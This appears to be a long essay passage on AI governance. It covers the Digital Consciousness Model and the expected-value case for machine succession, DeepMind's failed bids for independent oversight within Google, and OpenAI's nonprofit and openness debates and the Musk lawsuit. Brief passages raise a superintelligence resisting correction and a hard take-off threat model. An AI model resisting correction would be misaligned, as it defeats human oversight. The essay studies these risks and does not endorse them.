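*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to weigh the evidence. Shiller led the group behind it, nine years after his defence of replacement. The paper uses 13 "stances" rather than a single theory of consciousness because experts disagree too much to settle on one. The stances range from established scientific theories to the informal view that something is conscious if it seems like a person when you deal with it.

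The model starts from 206 indicators, which range from properties that are easy to check, such as whether a system is made mainly of carbon compounds, to ones that need judgement, such as whether it keeps a representation of itself. Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each property. For each stance, the model calculates how much these estimates should raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious. It then averages the results across stances, giving more weight to those that a small group of specialists found plausible.

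Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that on some stances about consciousness it favoured their being conscious. The evidence was much stronger against ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot from the 1960s. The same method gave strong evidence that chickens are conscious and very strong evidence that humans are.

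These comparisons are more useful than any single percentage, and the team urges particular caution about the probabilities. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. Researchers also understand little about how the newest systems work internally, and the companies that own them don't share the details with outsiders.

Including carbon among the indicators is not the carbon-chauvinism that Bostrom condemned, because carbon can be evidence about whether a being feels pain without making the pain matter more. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on living tissue. If they are true, silicon machines are not conscious, so their minds are not like ours in the way that substrate non-discrimination requires.

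In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, published in 2025, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. But even if some machines became conscious, the ones that succeeded humanity might not be. For example, a laboratory might build a conscious machine in 2050 while unconscious ones ran the economy.

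There is even less evidence about whether a conscious machine's life would go well. Shiller assumed in 2017 that designers could leave out cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy. They might be able to, but companies design AI to be useful to customers. Some companies have begun to take precautions. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. Such precautions follow from the claim that machines could have moral status, and companies can adopt them without accepting succession.

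### A 30% chance

Suppose humanity's successors have a 50% chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 60% chance of living good lives. Replacing humans then has a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of producing successors with good lives, a 20% chance of producing conscious successors whose lives go badly, and a 50% chance of producing successors that aren't conscious.

Someone who cares only about total welfare might still take the gamble if the possible gain were big enough. Suppose the future with humans is worth 1, a future of conscious machines with good lives is worth *S*, and an unconscious future is worth 0. If a future of bad lives also counts as 0, replacement is worth 0.3*S* on average, so *S* has to be more than about 3.3 for replacement to be the better choice. If bad lives are as bad as the good ones are good, replacement is worth only 0.3*S* − 0.2*S* = 0.1*S*, and *S* has to be more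 than 10.

| Chance that successors are conscious | *S* needed if bad lives count as 0 | *S* needed if bad lives count against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 25 |
| 5% | 33 | 100 |

Humans might live badly too, or die out for some other reason, which would lower all these figures. But the case for replacement still needs a large *S*, which its supporters usually justify by pointing to the huge number of machines that could live across the galaxy. If *S* is a million, even a 5% chance of consciousness is more than enough.

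But humans could keep the Earth while conscious machines settle everywhere else, as Moravec proposed. Measured against that future, *S* is barely above 1, far below every figure in the table.

Nobody has to take the gamble immediately, either. Suppose *S* is 10 and bad lives count as 0, so replacement now is worth 3 on average. If people could first find out whether the machines would be conscious and live well, they would go ahead in the 30% of cases where the answer was yes and keep the human future in the other 70%. That would be worth 3.7 on average, minus any value lost by waiting. Waiting would be better unless it reduced the value of the machines' future by nearly a quarter.

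If *S* is a million, the human future hardly affects the sum, so this reason for waiting almost disappears. But improving the machines' prospects becomes enormously valuable. Research that raised the chance of good machine lives from 30% to 31% would justify a delay that meant losing up to 3% of the machines' future. So even people who care only about total welfare, and would not mind if humans disappeared, have a strong reason to study machine consciousness before letting machines take over.

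## DeepMind's attempts to bind Google

After larger companies outbid DeepMind for Geoffrey Hinton and his students, Demis Hassabis decided he could not keep DeepMind independent and had to sell it. He and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, then set conditions for the buyer to try to get the protection they had expected from independence.

### The terms of the sale

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company built. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) revealed the board to the public on 26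 January 2014.

The founders gave up money for these conditions, which is good evidence that they meant them. They could be demanding because they had two bidders, and they had more bargaining power then than at any later time. They may also have been able to do without either bidder. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games.

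Hodson also revealed that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work. The companies kept the board members' names secret, but another source said all three DeepMind founders were on it, which would mean the board was not independent of DeepMind, even if it was independent of Google.

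Even if every clause was enforceable, the agreement had a gap, because it applied only to AGI and somebody would have to decide when a system qualified. AI systems have improved in many small steps, and Google could sell each new system while the board waited for one that counted as AGI.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board's only known meeting took place on 14 August 2015 in a conference room beside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson lists Musk, Hassabis, Larry Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others as attendees.

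Musk dismissed the board as worthless, but he was a poor judge of it because he was already talking with Sam Altman about the rival laboratory that became OpenAI. Hoffman later became a director of OpenAI. Page and Schmidt ran the company the board was supposed to restrain, and Hassabis ran the laboratory it was supposed to oversee. So at least five of those present had, or would soon have, a stake in what DeepMind did.

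Google had a reasonable objection to continuing with such a board, since its members could have used DeepMind's plans at OpenAI. But Google could have replaced them with people who had no stake in any AI company, such as judges or retired scientists, although the new members might have understood less of what DeepMind told them.

The board also had little to decide, because its main power concerned AGI and DeepMind's best-known system at the time played Atari games. If such a board does not meet until AGI is near, it will have no experience and no staff when it is needed.

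### Project Mario

Four days before the meeting, Google had announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, with its more experimental businesses as separate subsidiaries. DeepMind's founders spent the next few years negotiating for more independence, under the code name Project Mario. Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis.

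The plan began with a nine-member board made up of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a proposed deal. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected that AI was central to Google. Alphabet could let a subsidiary that made thermostats or balloons operate independently, but Pichai was being asked to give up some control over the technology he expected Google's future products to depend on.

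His objection shows why success helped the founders less than they might have hoped. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 made DeepMind more famous and its researchers harder to replace, which gave the founders more bargaining power. But it also made DeepMind more valuable to Google, so Google had more to lose by letting it go.

The founders then set out to raise $5 billion in outside money, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) cites Mallaby's finding that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to release DeepMind.

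These sums were large compared with DeepMind's costs at the time. It lost £282 million in 2017, after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. In 2019 it lost £477 million, about $660 million. At that rate Hoffman's pledge would have covered its losses for about eighteen months, and $5 billion would have covered them for about seven and a half years. But during those years companies began spending billions of dollars on computers to train language models, so the money would probably have run out much sooner.

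DeepMind's founders could not buy the company's independence unless Google agreed to sell, because Google owned all of it, including its code and patents. They could threaten to resign and start again with Hoffman's money, and many researchers might have followed them. Hodson thought this loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power, because Google would rather have DeepMind's researchers working for it at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple.

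But carrying out the threat would have hurt the founders' cause. They would have left their most advanced work at Google, without the people who worried most about it, and then had to race against the company. Hassabis wanted the best researchers on one team, and a walkout would have split them between two. Alphabet also gave the founders a financial reason to stay. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had made them wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at about £100 million, but thought Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his work.

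The founders wanted DeepMind to become what they called a "global interest company", which would serve the world rather than a shareholder. OpenAI's founders were arguing over their own company's structure at about the same time. The terms discussed for DeepMind in 2018 included $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. Alphabet was the only likely source of so much money. It would have been paying for technology it no longer controlled, but DeepMind's dependence on those payments could have let Alphabet get its way even without a board seat.

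### Nine votes

If the board of nine had gone ahead and decided by simple majority, five votes would have been enough. If each company's three members had voted together, either side would have needed two of the three independents to win, so it was important who chose the independents.

| Who chooses the independents | Starting position, DeepMind to Alphabet | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet chooses all three | 3 to 6 | Alphabet |
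| DeepMind chooses all three | 6 to 3 | DeepMind |
| Each side chooses one, and they agree on the third | 4 to 4 | The jointly chosen member |
| Both sides must agree on all three | 3 to 3 | Any two of the independents |

The table assumes that directors always vote with whoever appointed them. Some would not, but even a slight leaning has a large effect. Suppose each independent, deciding separately, supports DeepMind with probability *p*. DeepMind wins if at least two of the three do, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is 50%, DeepMind wins half the disputed votes. At 40% it wins about 35% of them, and at 30% about 22%. Alphabet could therefore have controlled the board with independents who merely tended to find its arguments a little more convincing.

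Requiring both sides to agree on every independent member would let either side prevent the board from forming, even though it looks like the fairest rule. If Alphabet stayed in charge until the seats were filled, it could keep control by rejecting candidates. Once formed, the board could still deadlock four to four if one independent member resigned and the other two disagreed. A tie would favour DeepMind if Alphabet needed the board's permission to use a system, but Alphabet if the board had to pass a motion to stop Alphabet from using it.

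Under British company law, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority unless the company's own rules give that director special protection. Without such protection, Alphabet, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could have responded to a lost board vote by appointing a more agreeable board within a month. Dividing the board seats would therefore have meant little unless the founders secured a change in DeepMind's ownership, or at least in its constitution.

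### Outsiders without power

DeepMind tried independent oversight in one part of its business. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because this required patients' records, he appointed a panel of well-known figures from British medicine and technology to review the work. *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a University of Cambridge paper by someone who worked with DeepMind Health, defends the panel as an attempt to do more than the law required.

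The panel's members had much less of a stake than the people who had met at SpaceX, and they could speak publicly about what they found, but they had no power to stop anything. Hodson reports that one of them, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, who votes on a company's board without working for it, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange. Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought its freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

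In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind Health into a new health division, with three days' notice to hospitals using Streams. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patients' data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with each hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google product did not let Google use the data for other products. Even if DeepMind kept to that, Huppert's argument is limited, because publicity can embarrass a company into handling data more carefully, but the panel could not stop DeepMind's owner from taking over the business it was reviewing.

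### How the talks ended

In late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the talks with Google about gaining more independence had ended. Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks* and other articles reported this the following month, based on reporting by Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of Olson's report, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind.

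Google's answer was fair but incomplete. It had bought DeepMind and covered its losses for seven years, and the founders had taken the money knowing who would own the company. But the founders could say that Google had accepted oversight as a condition of the sale in 2014. They had asked for outsiders to supervise Google, but Olson reported that an internal council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would instead review DeepMind's work.

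DeepMind said in a statement that it had explored different structures over the years and was happy with its "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy means choosing which research to do and whom to hire. The founders had wanted control over what happened to the results but did not get it.

By then Pichai also ran Alphabet, having succeeded Page in December 2019. After ChatGPT appeared, he merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2023) said the changes would speed up progress and help it develop more capable systems safely. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, which gave him influence over far more of Google's AI. He has defended staying at Google by arguing that it gives him a say in decisions.

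A chief executive who wants a dangerous model held back can say so before its release, while an outside board may hear about the model afterwards. But that influence depends on one person keeping the job and the owner's confidence. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the laboratory to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

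Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis may still have influence with Pichai, but nothing in the arrangement obliges Pichai to heed his advice.

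### The ban on military use

The other condition of the sale lasted longer, at least in public. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise applied a ban similar to DeepMind's to the whole company.

The promise was broader than the 2014 condition but easier to undo, because Google could rewrite its own policy alone. It removed the passage in February 2025. Hassabis defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with their governments on national security. He may sincerely have changed his mind, since AI had become far more important to armies over those eleven years. But the founders had wanted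 a ban partly because people's views, including their own, change under pressure.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google DeepMind develops Gemini, so the deal is hard to reconcile with the original condition. The companies have not published the 2014 contract, which may have contained exceptions or an end date. Even an absolute ban would have been hard to enforce, because Google controlled both signatories once it owned DeepMind, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent.

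Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal because of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions several employees who publicly gave the deal as their reason for leaving.

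In May a group in London began the first formal campaign for a union at a leading AI laboratory. A union would give researchers something the founders never had, a way to withhold their work collectively without abandoning it to Google. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have already disagreed about which staff it would represent.

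Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements similar to Google's. Anthropic's managers could refuse because no parent company could overrule them, but they lost a very large customer to competitors that signed. Even if DeepMind had won its independence, it would have faced the same pressure, and its board would have had to decide how much revenue to give up to keep the ban.

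### A watchdog for every company

In July 2026, a few weeks before he stepped aside, Hassabis proposed a body to oversee all the leading laboratories (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, charges them for it and answers to a government regulator. At first, companies would volunteer their most advanced models for up to 30 days of testing before release, to check for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, the government could require models to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

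This would fix several weaknesses of the arrangements Hassabis had tried inside Google. The law would give the body authority even if it owned no laboratory. Instead of threatening to leave, it could keep a model out of the American market. The rules would also apply to foreign and open models, so a careful company would lose less business to careless ones.

Independent members would hold most of the seats on the body's board. With eight of, say, fifteen seats, they could outvote everybody else if they agreed, whereas on the board of nine they could only choose between DeepMind and Alphabet. Hassabis wanted Turing Award winners and other experts to fill many of these seats. Such people know the technology, but many of them work for AI companies, own shares in them or have students who do. The companies would also fund the body, so it would need an income that they could not reduce after an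 unwelcome decision.

The body would have none of these legal powers while testing remained voluntary. Companies in a hurry could skip the tests, and those most likely to do so are the ones whose models most need testing. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026 and expected compulsory testing to follow quickly, but he did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

A watchdog that answered to the United States government would also have a conflict of interest. The government could restrain Google in a way that DeepMind's founders never could, but it was also a customer, and three months earlier it had bought the use of Gemini for any lawful purpose. The watchdog might find it much harder to stop the Pentagon from using a dangerous model than to stop a company from releasing one to the public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency modelled on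 the one that certifies aircraft. Such an agency would depend less on the companies' money, but it would still answer to a government that was Google's customer.

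## OpenAI's nonprofit and its promise of openness

OpenAI's founders hoped to do without an owner like the one DeepMind's founders had tried to restrain. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of "humanity as a whole" and had no need to make money. It would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business had committed $1 billion.

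OpenAI's founders feared that a company with shareholders might put profit before safety, so they made OpenAI a nonprofit with no shareholders. They also feared that whoever built advanced AI first might use it to dominate everyone else, so they planned to give OpenAI's results away. Neither commitment depended on the other, since a nonprofit can keep its research secret and a for-profit company can publish its research, as Google often did.

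### What the founders promised

Three days before the announcement, a lawyer for the founders filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. OpenAI later attached the certificate to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed to join California's register of charities. The certificate irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, any remaining property would go to another charity or to a government.

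OpenAI's promise about openness was weaker. It would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left its directors to decide when open sourcing was applicable.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed one to seven directors, who were also its only members and had the sole right to elect and remove directors. OpenAI had no owner, but the directors controlled it, and the public it was supposed to serve could not vote them out. Only the courts and the state attorneys general, who supervise charities, could overrule them.

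The founders had never planned to publish everything. In June 2015, according to emails in the LessWrong post *OpenAI email archives*, Altman suggested a governing board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". In November he proposed that anyone wanting to release a technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's consent. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

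OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced a press release promising to distribute AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The text now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", but OpenAI did not necessarily drop the word later, because Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quoted the phrase without it six days after the launch.

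OpenAI made firmer statements to the tax authorities, writing that it did not plan to help develop commercial products and intended to make its research freely available to the public, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

The $1 billion figure was chosen largely for appearances. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. In a March 2024 blog post, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was about an eighth of the sum announced.

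### The argument for sharing

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes:

1. Most people will use AI for decent purposes.
2. If many people have AIs of similar power, together they can stop the few who misuse theirs.
3. If one person or company has an AI far more powerful than any other, nobody can stop it when something goes wrong.

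Conclusion: AI should be freely available to everyone.

Levy asked whether OpenAI's openness would also help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity keeps its criminals in check because most people are good, and he expected many AIs to restrain bad actors in the same way.

Societies can contain criminals because most crimes hurt a few people and leave time to catch the culprit. Containment fails if attack is much easier than defence, the question Joy had put to Merkle at Stanford. Suppose each holder of a technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe with it, through malice or by accident. With five holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5%. With 5,000 holders it is more than 99%, and the responsible ones make no difference unless they can stop a catastrophe that has already begun.

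Openness also helped OpenAI recruit, because good researchers like to publish. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. It needed something other than money to attract such people, and part of what it offered was the chance to share their work publicly.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

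Levy had asked about Dr. Evil, who wants to use a superintelligence for bad ends, but Alexander thought that question assumed somebody could control one. He was more worried about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and does not stop to check whether the machine is safe. Dr. Good is willing to spend years testing, and so needs a head start to beat Dr. Amoral. Publishing each discovery would remove that head start, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone equally careless, could download it and switch the machine on while Dr. Good was still testing.

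This argument assumes a hard take-off, in which AI advances too fast for anybody to correct a mistake. Alexander pointed out that evolution took millions of years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands of years more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. So perhaps the hard part is reaching the level of a cow, and the rest mostly takes more neurons. The argument also assumes that powerful AI is hard to control. Google's engineers had spent years perfecting its maps, which still occasionally directed people off cliffs, and a superintelligence might resist the kind of correction that Google can make to a map.

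Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and obeyed its users, but he thought the plan would hardly be needed in that case. Microsoft had once seemed likely to dominate computing, but competitors overtook it. Governments also break up monopolies and would notice a company that was becoming a rival power. If AI improved quickly and still obeyed its users, he argued, Dr. Evil would become a real danger and should not get the plans either.

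Alexander did not discuss how AI could lead to tyranny slowly. A company might become powerful over many years with a government's help, or the government itself might use AI to make opposition impossible. He also wrote that he could live with Google taking over the world, since Larry Page might be no worse than many existing rulers. That is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, but a ruler with a superintelligence might be impossible to remove.

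His example of a sudden take-off was an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January and was building a ring around the sun by 1 February. AI has instead improved over a decade, in full public view. This weakens his first assumption, at least up to the present level of AI, but does not affect the second.

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, argued that a secret project would need so many resources and so much contact with the world that governments could find and stop it. That may be true of training a large system from scratch, but it is less true of downloading a finished system and running it, which takes far fewer computers.

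### What openness does to a race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave the most thorough analysis. He accepted that openness would probably do good in the short term by spreading useful software cheaply. But he worried about the final stage of a race to build superintelligence, when a developer may need to stop and work on safety.

Suppose the safety work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still be three months ahead. If publishing its methods has cut the lead to two months, doing the work would leave it four months behind. Similarly, if the safe version of a system runs more slowly than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it without falling behind.

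Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share their code may build machines with the same flaw, which could then all fail together. Even a stable balance among AIs might not protect people. Early humans also competed with one another, he wrote, but this did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

He acknowledged that openness made it less likely that one small group would capture all the benefits. But if everybody knows the same methods, whoever has the most computers has the advantage. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. OpenAI's openness was supposed to stop Google from controlling AI, but the following January Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI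 who had moved to Tesla, wrote in an email to Musk that if OpenAI could not compete seriously but kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free".

Bostrom preferred partial openness, with outsiders able to examine a laboratory's goals and contribute to its safety work. A post published by the Future of Life Institute likewise argued that complete secrecy and complete openness would both be bad, and that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. Publishing a method for detecting deception in AI helps both careful and careless developers be safer, unlike publishing a method for making AI more capable.

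### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the court documents sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

He did not dispute Alexander's reasoning. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

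Sutskever's plan was sensible if OpenAI could tell when it was getting close to advanced AI. In a sudden take-off, it might have had little warning, and it could not take back what it had published. The plan also removed the protection that Musk and Altman had described to Levy. Once OpenAI stopped sharing its science, everyone else would have to trust its directors to share the benefits, just as they would have had to trust Google.

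The founders did not completely hide this. In March 2016 OpenAI's technology chief, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be for a dangerous technology. The draft did not mention recruitment. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training methods, citing both competition and safety.

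### The need for billions

Because OpenAI's openness was temporary, keeping AI out of the wrong hands depended mostly on its nonprofit structure. That structure became a problem in 2017, when the founders decided that donations could not pay for building AGI.

Sutskever explained the problem to Musk in June. Until recently, a big computer cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but not a single large one quickly, so universities could keep up with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of processors in one experiment a hundred times larger than before. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics processors, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total, a limit more than seventy times what the nonprofit raised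 in donations.

Brockman later told Musk that donors were willing to give something, but that there was a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk said in July 2017 that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, according to a message Brockman sent that day. Brockman then proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unknown date, a government project.

On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step. On 28 August California's attorney general received OpenAI's charity registration, in which OpenAI said it wanted "to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". The same day Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, sent Musk notes on a private discussion about who would control the new company.

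### Musk's terms

According to Zilis's notes, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread out after the first two or three years. Musk found the notes "very annoying" and suggested that the two men go and start a company.

In a December blog post, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI was defending itself against his lawsuit and chose which messages to publish, but Musk's own email of 13 September supports much of this account. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

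The others might have doubted it because of how the board would work. Musk would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen, and with sixteen directors his four would have only a quarter of the votes. But adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two members of a seven-person board could block a newcomer. Musk's four could therefore have kept their majority for as long as he liked.

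Two days later, by OpenAI's account, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. On 20 September, Sutskever sent the email about an "AGI dictatorship". In it, he and Brockman objected that Musk's structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had been afraid to raise this earlier and admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from pressing the point.

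They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Brockman and Sutskever were right to judge the structure by what it allowed, regardless of Musk's promises. The same test would have applied to anyone else who ended up in charge.

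### From Tesla to a capped profit

The founders spent the following months looking for money. They considered selling digital tokens to the public, but the idea worried OpenAI's safety researchers and Musk refused to support it. On 31 January 2018, after Karpathy sent him figures showing how far Google led in research papers, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow", and Musk said this was exactly right.

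Tesla could have funded OpenAI, but it would also have become an owner. Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. According to OpenAI, its staff also did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless it raised billions of dollars a year.

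In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit would control. Investors' returns were limited, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was a hundred times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. A year earlier Altman had been considering a limit of fifty times.

The draft that Altman sent Musk before the announcement describes several safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to accept that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

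### Control on paper

In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody disputed their right to do so. But Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its money, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them held stakes in the company that they would soon have a chance to sell. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that he returned after the board that ousted him was replaced.

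The directors controlled the company legally, but its value depended on employees who could leave and computers it did not own. They could have held firm and let the company collapse, which was arguably defensible if they thought the company was dangerous. But most of its researchers would then have gone to Microsoft, where no charity had any say.

In 2017 Musk told his co-founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. Musk's view proved correct in 2023, because OpenAI was worth little without its staff. Brockman and Sutskever's view may still apply later, if AI comes to do most of a laboratory's research. Employees would then be much less able to stop the laboratory's leaders by walking out, and formal control would matter more.

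### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict of 18 May 2026 was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The law allowed three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The jurors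 found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

Musk testified that he did not understand how OpenAI had changed until 2023. That was hard to believe, because Altman had emailed him the plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019. Musk could answer that OpenAI later became something different from a small company controlled by a charity. In October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch".

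The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk could point to the certificate, which forbade private gain and permanently dedicated OpenAI's assets to charity, while OpenAI could cite the words "when applicable" and the nonprofit's continuing control. In a letter to California's attorney general the year before, OpenAI (2025) had denied breaching a "purported charitable trust" and said such arguments echoed those of competitors.

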